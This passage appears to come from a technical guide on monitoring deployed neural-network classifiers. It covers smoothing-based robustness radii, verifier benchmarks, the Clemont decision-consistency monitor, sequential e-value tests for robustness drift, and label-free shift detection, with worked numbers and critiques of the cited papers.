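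The method's main advantage is that it scales to large datasets. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when no other certified defence had proved feasible on that dataset. The classifier was correct and certifiably robust at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites later results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the main weakness is the time needed for prediction and certification.

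A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is not directly comparable to an ε of 4/255 in the maximum norm. For an image with 150,528 colour values, that radius allows every value to change by only about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Covering changes of 4 steps in every value would take a Euclidean radius of about 6.1. Smoothing with this kind of noise is therefore a poor way to check a maximum-norm requirement on large images.

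### Using the radius to reject inputs

Liu and colleagues proposed measuring the radius in operation to decide which answers to trust. They based the proposal on two observations:

- Correctly classified inputs have much larger radii, on average, than misclassified ones, including those produced by attacks.
- The radii of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution.

The size difference is to be expected, because networks tend to make mistakes near the borders between classes, and attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation stop just across a border.

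The simplest version of their design sets a threshold and rejects any input whose radius is not provably above it, which takes a single incomplete check. They tried it on a digit classifier with 98.62% accuracy, using 100 inputs of each kind. The FGSM attack takes one step of fixed size, here 0.1, and the C&W attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

| Threshold | Correct inputs rejected | Misclassified inputs rejected | FGSM inputs rejected | C&W inputs rejected |
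|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

These results are good, but in ordinary use the network classifies far more inputs correctly than incorrectly. It misclassifies about 138 of 10,000 unperturbed digits. A threshold of 0.010 would reject about 104 of those along with 296 correctly classified digits, so roughly three in four rejections would be false alarms. The error rate among accepted inputs would still fall from 1.38% to about 0.36%, which may be worthwhile if a person can check the 4% of inputs that are rejected.

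The method did worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a network that was only 73.66% accurate. The average radius was 0.0017 for both correctly classified images and FGSM images, so no threshold could reliably separate them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy.

The evidence for the normal distribution is weaker. The paper reports normally distributed radii for 25 of the 34 networks tested, but at its stated cut-off of 0.05, the published p-values give only 22. Passing such a test with 100 inputs also doesn't prove that the radii are normally distributed.

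A second design uses this observation and keeps a sliding window of 50 accepted inputs. It accepts a new input if its radius is above the threshold or if adding it does not make the window look much less normal. When 100 correctly classified inputs, one misclassified input and 400 attacks arrived in separate blocks, the design rejected every bad input and only three good ones. It did worse when the inputs arrived in random order, but the paper's wording leaves it unclear whether 28 of the 400 attacks got through or only 28 were caught. The threshold alone rejected all the bad inputs and 13 good ones, so the simpler design is the safer choice.

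Yan and Weng later found the same difference in radii on larger networks, including a vision transformer on ImageNet. With ordinary training, one network they tested had a median radius of 0.00089 at correctly classified inputs and 0.00017 at misclassified ones. Adversarial training raised the medians to 0.00334 and 0.00049, but the chance that a random correctly classified input had a larger radius than a random misclassified one stayed at about 82% to 83%.

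Adversarial training therefore made the network more robust without making the radius better at identifying mistakes. It also invalidated old thresholds. A threshold of 0.0005 lies between the two original medians, but it would accept almost half of the retrained network's misclassified inputs. The team has to set a new threshold with labelled data after every retraining.

### Stable and wrong

A network can be perfectly robust by every measure in this section and never find a defective part. Suppose it answers "sound" to every photograph from the production line. No perturbation can change its answer, so its radius is unlimited everywhere, its robust fraction is 1, and attacks never succeed against it. Smoothing gives it the largest radius that the number of copies allows. If 2% of parts are defective, it is also 98% accurate.

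Real networks can fail partly in this way. In an earlier example, pruning increased the small classifier's radius because the pruned version assigned almost every input to class one. An unexplained rise in radii should therefore trigger an alarm, just as a fall does. A team can also track the share of inputs that receive each answer, which requires no labels and would expose the constant network at once. To find subtler errors, someone has to label a small random sample regularly and check accuracy for each class.

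Attackers can exploit the same weakness by making a wrong answer stable, since a large radius is evidence only of stability. Liu and colleagues believe that even an attacker who knew their method would find it hard to produce misclassified inputs with large radii. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because on most of the digit networks, FGSM inputs made with a step of 0.1 had larger radii than those made with 0.05. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

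### What verifiers can handle now

The most recent data on verifier capacity come from the 2026 verification competition. The table shows how many cases the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled with a proof or a valid counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues. The tool ran on a cloud machine with one 24 GB graphics card.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
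| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

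The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every case for the largest network but only 62% of cases for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The cases for the largest network ranged from changing one pixel to changing all of them, while transformers contain operations that are hard to bound. None of the benchmark networks is close to the size of a large language model.

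An owner can't assume these percentages will hold for another network. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmarks for the image classifiers with 100 and 200 classes and removed inputs that a quick method could already verify, which left harder cases than average. But the team had also trained those networks with verification in mind, and a network without such training may be much harder to verify.

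On the classifiers with 100 classes, α,β-CROWN usually took about one second to find a counterexample. Most proofs took about 19 seconds on the smaller network and 25 on the larger one, though some took only 2 or 3. The unsettled cases ran for the full 100 seconds.

Longer time limits reduce timeouts but don't eliminate them. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six robustly trained image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out, ranging from 1.3% on one network to 14.3% on another. These timeouts made it unclear which of two networks was more robust. The verifier proved 66.0% of test images correct and robust for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one. If the unsettled images were all robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, reversing the ranking.

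The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one such result. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second overall and had no such results. A monitor can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, although the winner proved only 123. This result needs particular caution because ACT gave ten wrong results elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had also removed most inputs with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

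A simple tool is sometimes enough. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs one attack and then one incomplete verification method, settled 149 of 150 cases on malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. On image classifiers with 100 classes, it found 33 counterexamples but proved no cases. An owner can try a tool like this first and move to a complete verifier only if too many inputs remain unsettled.

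### Every input or a sample

Measuring every input makes sense when the result affects how that input is handled, for example when a scan with a low radius is sent to a doctor. The hospital scanner from the earlier example handles 40 patients a day. With a limit of 100 seconds per check, verifying all their scans takes at most 67 minutes at one ε, or about nine hours for a full radius search with eight checks per scan.

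The production line produces a photograph every 8.6 seconds. If its network resembled the smaller classifier with 100 classes, running one 19-second check per photograph would require more than two machines, and a radius search would require about 18, not counting timeouts. The RR-Fast estimate takes only a few runs of the network, so it can be computed for every photograph. A vehicle that must react within a tenth of a second also has to rely on such an estimate, although verifiers and smoothing can reuse some work between similar frames, as later sections explain.

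A random sample is enough to learn whether robustness has changed overall. Verifying 300 photographs with a limit of 100 seconds each takes at most 8 hours and 20 minutes, and this can run overnight because no immediate decision depends on it. The sample has to come from all inputs, including those a monitor rejected.

Sampling can miss a rare problem. If a new reflection makes one photograph in a thousand fragile, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The team can therefore verify a random sample and also run a fast estimate on every input, sending the inputs with the lowest estimates to the verifier. It has to keep the two sets of results separate, because adding inputs selected for low estimates to the random sample would make the robust fraction look lower than it is.

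## Comparing each decision with similar past decisions

The measurements in the previous section need the network's weights or many extra runs, and an owner who buys decisions from an outside supplier may be unable to get either. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that needs only each input and the answer it received. The tool, Clemont, stores past decisions and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar answers.

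### Robustness of a run

A *run* is the sequence of inputs x₁ to xₙ that a network received, together with its outputs z₁ to zₙ. The run has *runtime input-output robustness* if, for every pair of decisions i and j,

d_X(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε implies d_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ,

where d_X is the distance between inputs and d_Z the distance between outputs. For a classifier, the output distance can be 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, with δ at 0.5, so that any difference in label within ε is a violation. For a network that estimates a temperature, δ might be half a degree.

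After each decision, the monitor returns the *witness set*, which contains every past decision with a similar input and a dissimilar output. If the set is empty, the monitor raises no alarm. In this example, ε is 0.1 and the inputs arrive from top to bottom.

| Input | Label | Past inputs within 0.1 | Witness set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | none | empty |
| 0.70 | A | none | empty |
| 0.58 | B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
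| 0.62 | A | 0.70 and 0.58 | 0.58 |

The third input, 0.58, raises an alarm, with 0.50 as the witness. The input 0.70 also has a different label, but it is 0.12 away, which is too far to count. The fourth input raises an alarm because it conflicts with 0.58. A person reviewing the two alarms would probably look at 0.58 first because it is involved in both, but the monitor cannot identify which label in a conflict is wrong.

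If 0.62 had arrived before 0.58, the monitor would have raised one alarm with two witnesses instead of two alarms with one witness each. It is better to log conflicting pairs than alarms, because only the number of alarms depends on the order of the inputs.

Each conflict also disproves local robustness at both inputs, because each input is a counterexample for the other. In the example, the network's answer changes somewhere between 0.50 and 0.58, so the owner knows without running a verifier that at least one of these inputs has a robustness radius of 0.04 or less.

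Gupta and colleagues call a classifier globally robust if the condition holds for every possible pair of inputs. They prove that every run of such a classifier is robust, since the pairs in a run are among the possible pairs. A single alarm therefore disproves global robustness. A run without alarms does not prove it, because someone could take a classifier with a robust run and change its answers at two nearby inputs that never occurred in that run. The run would be the same, but the new classifier would not be globally robust.

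The definition assumes that a single classifier made all the decisions. After an update, the stored labels come from the old network, and a conflict between an old label and a new one may only mean that the new network has corrected a mistake. The team should either relabel the stored inputs with the new network or start again with an empty history.

### Searching the history

Finding the witnesses is a *fixed-radius nearest neighbour search*, which returns every stored point within a given distance of a new one. Gupta and colleagues treat two decisions with similar outputs as infinitely far apart, so the search returns only conflicts. Most fast algorithms for this problem assume a fixed set of points, but a monitor's history grows with every decision.

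*Brute force* compares the new input with every stored one, so the time per decision grows in proportion to both the number of stored inputs and the number of values in each. Brute force needs no preparation and works with any distance measure.

An *index* arranges the stored inputs so that a search can skip most of them. Rebuilding it after every decision would take too long, so Clemont keeps recent inputs in a short-term buffer and searches the buffer by checking every input in it. When the buffer reaches a chosen size τ, Clemont moves the buffered inputs into the long-term store and rebuilds the index.

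The best τ balances the time spent rebuilding against the time spent searching the buffer. Suppose a rebuild takes 5 seconds and comparing the new input with one buffered input takes 0.01 ms. With τ at 1,000, rebuilding takes an average of 5 ms per decision and searching the buffer another 5 ms. With τ at 100 or 10,000, the total averages about 50 ms. But the decision that follows a rebuild may have to wait the full 5 seconds unless the rebuild runs in the background.

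Clemont can use two kinds of index. A *k-d tree* repeatedly divides the input space in two and searches only the parts near the new input. It works well when inputs have few values, because the search time grows with n^(1−1/d), where n is the number of stored inputs and d is the number of values in each. For a million stored inputs, this is 1,000 if d is 2, but more than 995,000 if d is 3,072, as it is for a small colour photograph. The other index, *sorting-based nearest neighbour* (SNN), gives each input a single key number. If two keys differ by more than ε, so do the inputs, so Clemont can discard stored inputs whose keys are more than ε from the new input's key without comparing them in full.

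Gupta and colleagues also designed a search that needs no rebuilding. It cuts the range of each value into intervals of width ε, which divides the input space into cells, and records the occupied cells in a *binary decision diagram*, a compact data structure from hardware verification. For a new input, the program checks its own cell and the adjacent ones:

- If all of them are empty, there are no close inputs.
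- If only the input's own cell is occupied, everything stored there is within ε.
- If an adjacent cell is occupied, the program compares the new input with the stored inputs in these cells by brute force.

In the example, 0.50 and 0.58 share the cell from 0.5 to 0.6. The cells on either side are empty when 0.58 arrives, so the program finds 0.50 without calculating a distance. When 0.62 arrives, both adjacent cells are occupied, so the program has to calculate distances and discards 0.50 as too far away. An input with 12 values has 531,440 adjacent cells, and the program can use the diagram to check them all at once.

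The last technique splits each input's values among several processors. Each processor finds the stored inputs that are close in its share of the values, and the program keeps those that every processor found. This is exact for the maximum norm, under which two inputs are within ε of each other exactly when each pair of corresponding values is. For the Euclidean norm, it can keep inputs that are too far apart. Two inputs that differ by 0.08 in each of two values, checked by different processors, would pass both checks at ε = 0.1, although their Euclidean distance is 0.113.

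| Search method | Distance measures |
|---|---|
| Brute force | Any |
| k-d tree with a buffer | Maximum norm and Euclidean norm |
| SNN with a buffer | Euclidean norm and some others, but not the maximum norm |
| Binary decision diagram | Maximum norm only |
| Splitting the values among processors | Maximum norm only |

All of these searches are exact, so they miss no conflicts and report no false ones. Approximate searches are faster but can make both kinds of mistake.

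### Violations on image classifiers

For each dataset, Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on the best and worst performing image networks from a public benchmark. An attack had altered some of the images, with a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The violation rates in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* appear to be fractions, although the column heading gives the unit as per cent. As a percentage, the figure for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would mean violations on just 0.948% of inputs. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the accuracy of the same networks with and without an attack, and the drop in accuracy nearly matches the violation rate if the rate is a fraction.

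| Dataset | Network | Drop in accuracy under attack | Published violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8 points | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robustly trained | 20.0 points | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weaker, robustly trained | 34.9 points | 0.344 |
| CIFAR-100 | Stronger, robustly trained | 32.6 points | 0.316 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.5 points | 0.767 |
| ImageNet | Robustly trained | about 20 points | 0.186 |

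The rates are therefore almost certainly fractions, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's rate was about 95%. The match also suggests that the run used each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images twice, once unaltered and once after an attack, which would account for its 20,000 inputs. Whenever the attack changed the label, the monitor found a conflict between the two copies.

Robust training clearly reduced violations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The difference on CIFAR-100 was small because the "base" network there was also trained to resist attacks, according to RobustBench. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 53.8%, compared with 75.2% for the stronger network. The attack changed the answer on about 65% of the images that the base network had classified correctly and on 43% of those that the stronger network had. The violation rates don't reflect this difference because the base network had fewer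 correct answers to lose.

These results show that the monitor finds conflicts when they are present, but not how often conflicts occur in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied most of the close pairs. If an attacker sends only the altered image, the monitor has no similar input to compare it with. An attacker who tries many small variations until the label changes is much easier to catch.

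### Time and memory

The same runs give the cost of monitoring. The times are averages per input, and the memory is for brute force.

| Dataset | Inputs in the run | Values per input | Brute force | k-d tree | k-d tree, 16 threads | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.7 ms | 6.1 ms | 1.9 ms | 2.2 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 3,072 | 5.5 ms | 32 ms | 9.7 ms | 2.1 GB |
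| ImageNet | 10,000 | 150,528 | 260 ms | 7,730 ms | 620 ms | 64 GB |

Brute force was the fastest method on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the k-d tree on 16 threads beat it on CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues attribute brute force's good performance to the short histories. In a longer test with 10.5 million records of 12 or 24 values each, the decision diagram was fastest when records had few values and ε was large, and brute force still did reasonably well. The diagram became the slowest method as the number of values rose.

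The monitor's speed does not depend on the size of the network, because the monitor never examines the network. Clemont handled a CIFAR-10 network with 366 million parameters as easily as a small one. No verifier in the 2026 competition could be expected to do the same.

A longer history needs more storage and may take too long to search. Suppose the production line from earlier sections takes 10,000 ImageNet-sized photographs a day. At the measured rate, the history would grow by 64 GB a day. Storing one byte per colour value would reduce this to 1.5 GB a day, or about 550 GB a year. If search time grows in proportion to the history, then after about two and a half weeks a brute-force search would take longer than the 8.6 seconds between photographs. The team could keep only the last week's decisions, but the monitor would then miss any conflict with an older one.

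### Distance in meaning

Two photographs of the same part in slightly different light can differ by far more than 8/255 in many pixels. To compare such images, Gupta and colleagues use a second network, DINOv2, which turns each image into a list of 384 numbers that represent its content. The monitor then measures the Euclidean distance between the lists. Using these lists also reduced the memory needed for the history of 10,000 ImageNet images from 64 GB to 376 MB.

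The alarms now also depend on the second network. When the researchers corrupted images more severely, the violation rate usually *fell*, although contrast was an exception. They suspect that the stronger corruption moved the corrupted image further from the original in DINOv2's list of numbers, until the pair no longer counted as similar. A team watching this rate could therefore see an apparent improvement while the images were getting worse. Replacing or retraining the second network changes all the distances, so the team would also have to choose ε again and recalculate the history.

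### Few neighbours or ambiguous ones

A run without alarms is weak evidence of robustness if hardly any inputs were close together. Close pairs are rare among photographs. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two from different classes are 0.27 apart in the maximum norm, far more than the monitor's ε of 8/255 (about 0.03). On the unaltered images alone, the monitor would probably have raised very few alarms for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even though the attack succeeded against that network on every image.

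The same separation makes the few alarms on photographs easy to interpret. In four standard image datasets, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images from different classes were more than 2ε apart, except for a handful of noisy examples. Two images within ε of each other therefore almost always belong to the same class, so if the network labels them differently, it has misclassified at least one.

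Gupta and colleagues also monitored *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, on datasets with 15 to 31 values per person. On records of criminal defendants, one ordinary network violated this requirement on 55.4% of inputs, and a version trained for fairness still violated it on 40.6%. On census records, the same kind of training cut the rate from 23.2% to 2.5%.

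Some of these conflicts may be correct behaviour. If a metal part counts as defective when it has a scratch longer than 0.5 mm, then parts with scratches of 0.49 and 0.51 mm should receive different labels, however similar the parts are. Someone therefore has to examine the witnesses before treating an alarm as an error. This takes the most work on data with many close pairs, which also give the monitor the most evidence.

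Alarm rates can also rise just because the history of past decisions grows. If the mix of inputs stays the same, a new input has about ten times as many neighbours in a history of 100,000 decisions as in one of 10,000, so it has more chances to conflict with one of them. The share of close pairs that conflict is a fairer measure, but to calculate it the monitor must also count close pairs with matching labels. The next section explains how to test whether this share has changed.

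### Inputs that actually occur

Gupta and colleagues accept that a robust run does not make the network robust, but argue that a network can be acceptable in practice if the inputs that expose its weaknesses never appear. A definition based on the actual run excludes those inputs and still applies when the data drifts. They intend the monitor to complement testing and verification before release.

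The argument is reasonable for judging how consistent past decisions were, but the monitor can still miss errors on inputs that did occur. For example, camera noise might make the network classify a sound part as defective. The system records only the noisy photograph, and the monitor raises no alarm unless the history contains a similar one labelled "sound". An owner who can send extra inputs to the network can partly fix this by submitting noisy copies of a few real photographs, which gives the monitor close pairs to compare even when none occur naturally.

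## Testing whether robustness has changed

A low weekly robust fraction can be due to chance, so the owner needs a rule for deciding when robustness has really fallen.

### A single comparison

Suppose the robust fraction was 95% before release, and this week 364 of 400 randomly chosen inputs (91%) are robust. If robustness had not changed, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or 1.09 percentage points, so this week's result is about 3.7 standard errors below 95%. A result this low would occur by chance only about 6 times in 10,000. For a single planned check, this is strong evidence that robustness has fallen.

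The calculation treats the 95% as exact. If that figure was estimated from 2,000 reference inputs, the standard formula for comparing two samples gives a gap of 3.2 standard errors. With 400 reference inputs, the gap is 2.2 standard errors.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the team raises an alarm when a weekly reading is more than 1.64 standard errors below the baseline, here below 93.2%. Over a year of 52 independent weekly checks, an unchanged network has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

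The team can divide the 5% among the 52 checks, which moves the alarm line to 3.1 standard errors, or 91.6%. The reading of 91% still counts as a fall, but a real fall to 93% would trigger an alarm in only about one week in seven. The team has to fix the number of checks in advance, and each check uses only that week's results.

Pooling all the results so far and retesting each week doesn't solve the problem. False alarms build up more slowly because the samples overlap, but the chance of at least one still approaches certainty over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate at any single sample size, but when they recalculated it as results arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon exceeded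 10%.

Choosing which result to examine has a similar effect. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) describes an analyst who watches error rates for several slices of the data and inspects the worst-looking slice whenever they choose. With ten or more slices, ordinary confidence intervals contained the true error rate at most 0.6% of the time.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends replacing p-values, the usual output of a fixed-size test, with *e-values*, which remain valid however often the team checks the data. An e-value is easiest to understand as the money won in a series of bets.

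### Accumulating evidence as wealth

The test is a running bet that more than 5% of inputs are non-robust, starting with a wealth of 1. It multiplies the wealth by 2.9 at each non-robust input and by 0.9 at each robust one, and it raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. From a wealth of 1, three non-robust inputs in a row are enough to raise the alarm. Ten robust inputs roughly cancel one non-robust input.

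These numbers come from a general rule that Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, uses for a classifier's scores. Each step multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(x − r),

where x is 1 for a non-robust input and 0 for a robust one, r is the highest acceptable non-robust rate, and λ is the size of the bet. Here r is 0.05 and λ is 2. The program may change λ over time, as long as it chooses each bet before seeing the next result.

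If exactly 5% of inputs are non-robust, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. The bets therefore make no profit on average, however long they continue. If the program stopped betting when the wealth reached 20, and this happened in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would push the average wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. This bound is *Ville's inequality*, and it holds whether the team checks the wealth after every input or once a month.

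At a higher non-robust rate p, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by p ln 2.9 + (1 − p) ln 0.9 per input. At a true rate of 15% this is 0.070. The wealth has to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 43 inputs. At 10% the growth is only 0.012 and the alarm takes about 260. (The real averages are somewhat longer, because the last bet usually carries the wealth past 20.)

The size of the bet determines which falls the test can detect.

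| Bet λ | Multipliers | Inputs to alarm at 15% | At 10% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 and 0.9 | 43 | 260 | usually no alarm |
| 1 | 1.95 and 0.95 | 53 | 145 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 1.475 and 0.975 | 81 | 186 | 384 |

With λ at 2, the wealth tends to shrink whenever the non-robust rate is below 9%, so the rate could stay at 8% for years without an alarm. The sample of 400, with 36 non-robust inputs and 364 robust ones, is a borderline case. Its final wealth is 0.98, even though the reading was 3.7 standard errors low. The same sample gives a final wealth of 215 with λ at 1 and 119 with λ at 0.5.

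The solution is to split the starting wealth equally among several bets and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20. The guarantee still holds because none of the bets makes a profit on average. With the three bets in the table, the sample of 400 ends with a total of about 112. At a true rate of 15%, the split delays the alarm from about 43 inputs to at most about 58. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares the two approaches over 100 steps in two test cases. A single fixed bet allowed an average of 35 violations above the permitted level in one case and 24 in the other, while a mixture of bets allowed about 14 in both.

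### Conditions for the guarantee

Ville's inequality requires that the next input has at most a 5% chance of being non-robust, whatever the earlier results were. Nearly identical camera frames break this condition, and three non-robust frames in a row are enough to raise an alarm. Drawing the sample at random from the week's stored inputs and checking it in random order largely removes the problem.

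Real data can badly violate the assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors of this general type raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the finished monitor on unchanged data and reporting how often it raises an alarm, along with checks for dependence between results.

The acceptable rate r also has to be correct. If a small reference sample gives a non-robust rate of 5% when the true rate is 6.5%, a test with λ at 0.5 will eventually raise an alarm on an unchanged network. In Leong's simulations on streams of 500 scores, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true reference value, at most 4.5% with a value estimated from 500 scores, and at most 2.2% with one estimated from 2,000. To be cautious, a team can set r to an upper confidence limit on the baseline rate instead of the estimate.

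A team that tests parts of the domain separately has to divide the error rate among the tests. With four part types on the production line, the team can set the alarm threshold for each test at 80 instead of 20. Detecting a rate of 15% for one type then takes about 62 inputs of that type instead of 43.

Long quiet periods delay the alarm by shrinking the wealth. After one week with exactly 20 non-robust inputs out of 400, the wealth is below one hundred-millionth. If the non-robust rate then jumps to 15%, the alarm takes about 310 inputs. If the same jump follows ten such weeks, the alarm takes about 2,700 inputs, or nearly seven weeks of sampling.

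Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. For the wealth test, the program only needs to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms are certain to occur eventually. With an alarm level of A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A inputs. At 400 inputs a week, a level of 20,800 gives an average of at least a year. A jump to 15% then takes about 140 inputs to detect, however long the quiet period was.

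### Harmful shifts and harmless ones

With a small enough bet, a wealth test will eventually detect a fall from 95% to 94.5%, which may not matter to the owner. Tests that look for any change in the inputs raise unnecessary alarms even more often. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one such method, the *conformal test martingale*, which bets against the hypothesis that the data still follow a single distribution. It reacted similarly to a slow drift that barely affected accuracy and to one that damaged it. Its evidence can also weaken once the shifted data become the norm.

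They propose testing only for harmful shifts. The owner chooses a loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerated increase. The method has three steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the baseline loss.
2. In operation, keep updating a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since monitoring began. This bound has to hold at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

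If the chance that U fails and the chance that L ever fails are each at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss must have a known range, such as 0 to 1, and the results must be independent. At least some operational inputs must have correct labels, though the labels may arrive late. The inputs may shift in any way and keep shifting.

For example, suppose 100 of 2,000 reference inputs are non-robust and the tolerance is five percentage points. An exact calculation gives a U of about 6%, so the alarm line is 11%. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound that ignores how little the results vary, gives a U of 8% and an alarm line of 13%. Using Hoeffding's inequality therefore makes the test less sensitive by two percentage points.

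In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network and tolerated an increase in error of 10 points. The only alteration that consistently triggered an alarm was moving the digits within the image, which looks harmless to a person. An operator who judged the alterations by eye would therefore have ranked them wrongly. In another experiment, with photographs in fog, only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

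Larger increases in loss are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

The average since monitoring began responds slowly to late changes. If the non-robust rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 18 months to reach an alarm line of 11%. A team that uses this method therefore has to restart it periodically and divide the error rate among the restarts.

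### Prediction-powered monitoring

Labels for operational data are usually scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many *synthetic labels*, which another model supplies. Their estimate of the loss is

η × (average synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs) + average of (true loss − η × synthetic loss) on labelled inputs.

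The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the error rate computed from the synthetic labels is 12% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs and 11% on 400 labelled inputs. The true rate on the labelled inputs is 14%, which is 3 points higher than the synthetic labels gave, so 3 points are added to the 12% and the corrected estimate is 15%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the synthetic labels are poor. If they are good, the estimate also varies less than an estimate from the labelled inputs alone. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and prove the same limit on false alarms. The limit holds if each time step has at least one correct label, the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, and η depends only on past data. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model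 that supplies the synthetic labels.

In the main experiments, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. The table shows when the average loss actually crossed the alarm line and roughly when each method raised its alarm.

| Task | Line crossed at step | Prediction-powered alarm | Alarm from true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
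| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The gain is small, at 30 to 40 steps out of delays of 160 to 250. When the program adjusted η automatically on the language task, the average alarm time ranged from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the weakest model brought almost no gain. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, so a team that wants 5% should expect longer delays.

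A method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses no labels from operation and can monitor a network that keeps updating itself. It replaces the true loss with a substitute, such as the network's uncertainty. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about how often the substitute is wrong, and that assumption is hard to check without labels. In the photograph experiment, the method raised no alarm during the period tested.

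### Disagreement between models

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) also works without labels from operation. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) bases D3M on the idea that a network's answers are doubtful where other, equally good networks would answer differently.

One method is to train the network so that its last layer gives a range of plausible class scores instead of a single set. The monitor can then sample many slightly different versions of the network without retraining it. During calibration, the monitor repeatedly draws a batch of familiar inputs and records the highest rate at which any sampled version disagrees with the network's normal answers. In operation, it makes the same calculation on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the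 recorded rates. This requires no access to the training data, which is useful when privacy rules restrict it.

The theory covers an idealised two-class version of the method, which searches through all classifiers that do well on the old data. If none of them disagrees with the network more often on the new data than on the old, the false alarm rate is close to the chosen level. If the largest disagreement is greater on the new data than on the old, the method detects a shift with high probability, given enough new inputs. Otherwise, the detection rate stays about as low as the false alarm rate, however many inputs the team collects. Training a more accurate network makes this failure less likely.

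The link from disagreement to error is weaker than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. Under that assumption, a higher error rate means that at least one good classifier, the correct one, disagrees with the network more often. To infer a higher error rate from more disagreement, they require disagreement to rise by more than 2κ, where κ is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the old and new data. No shift can meet this condition, because disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that the error rate has risen, and the case for D3M depends on its experiments.

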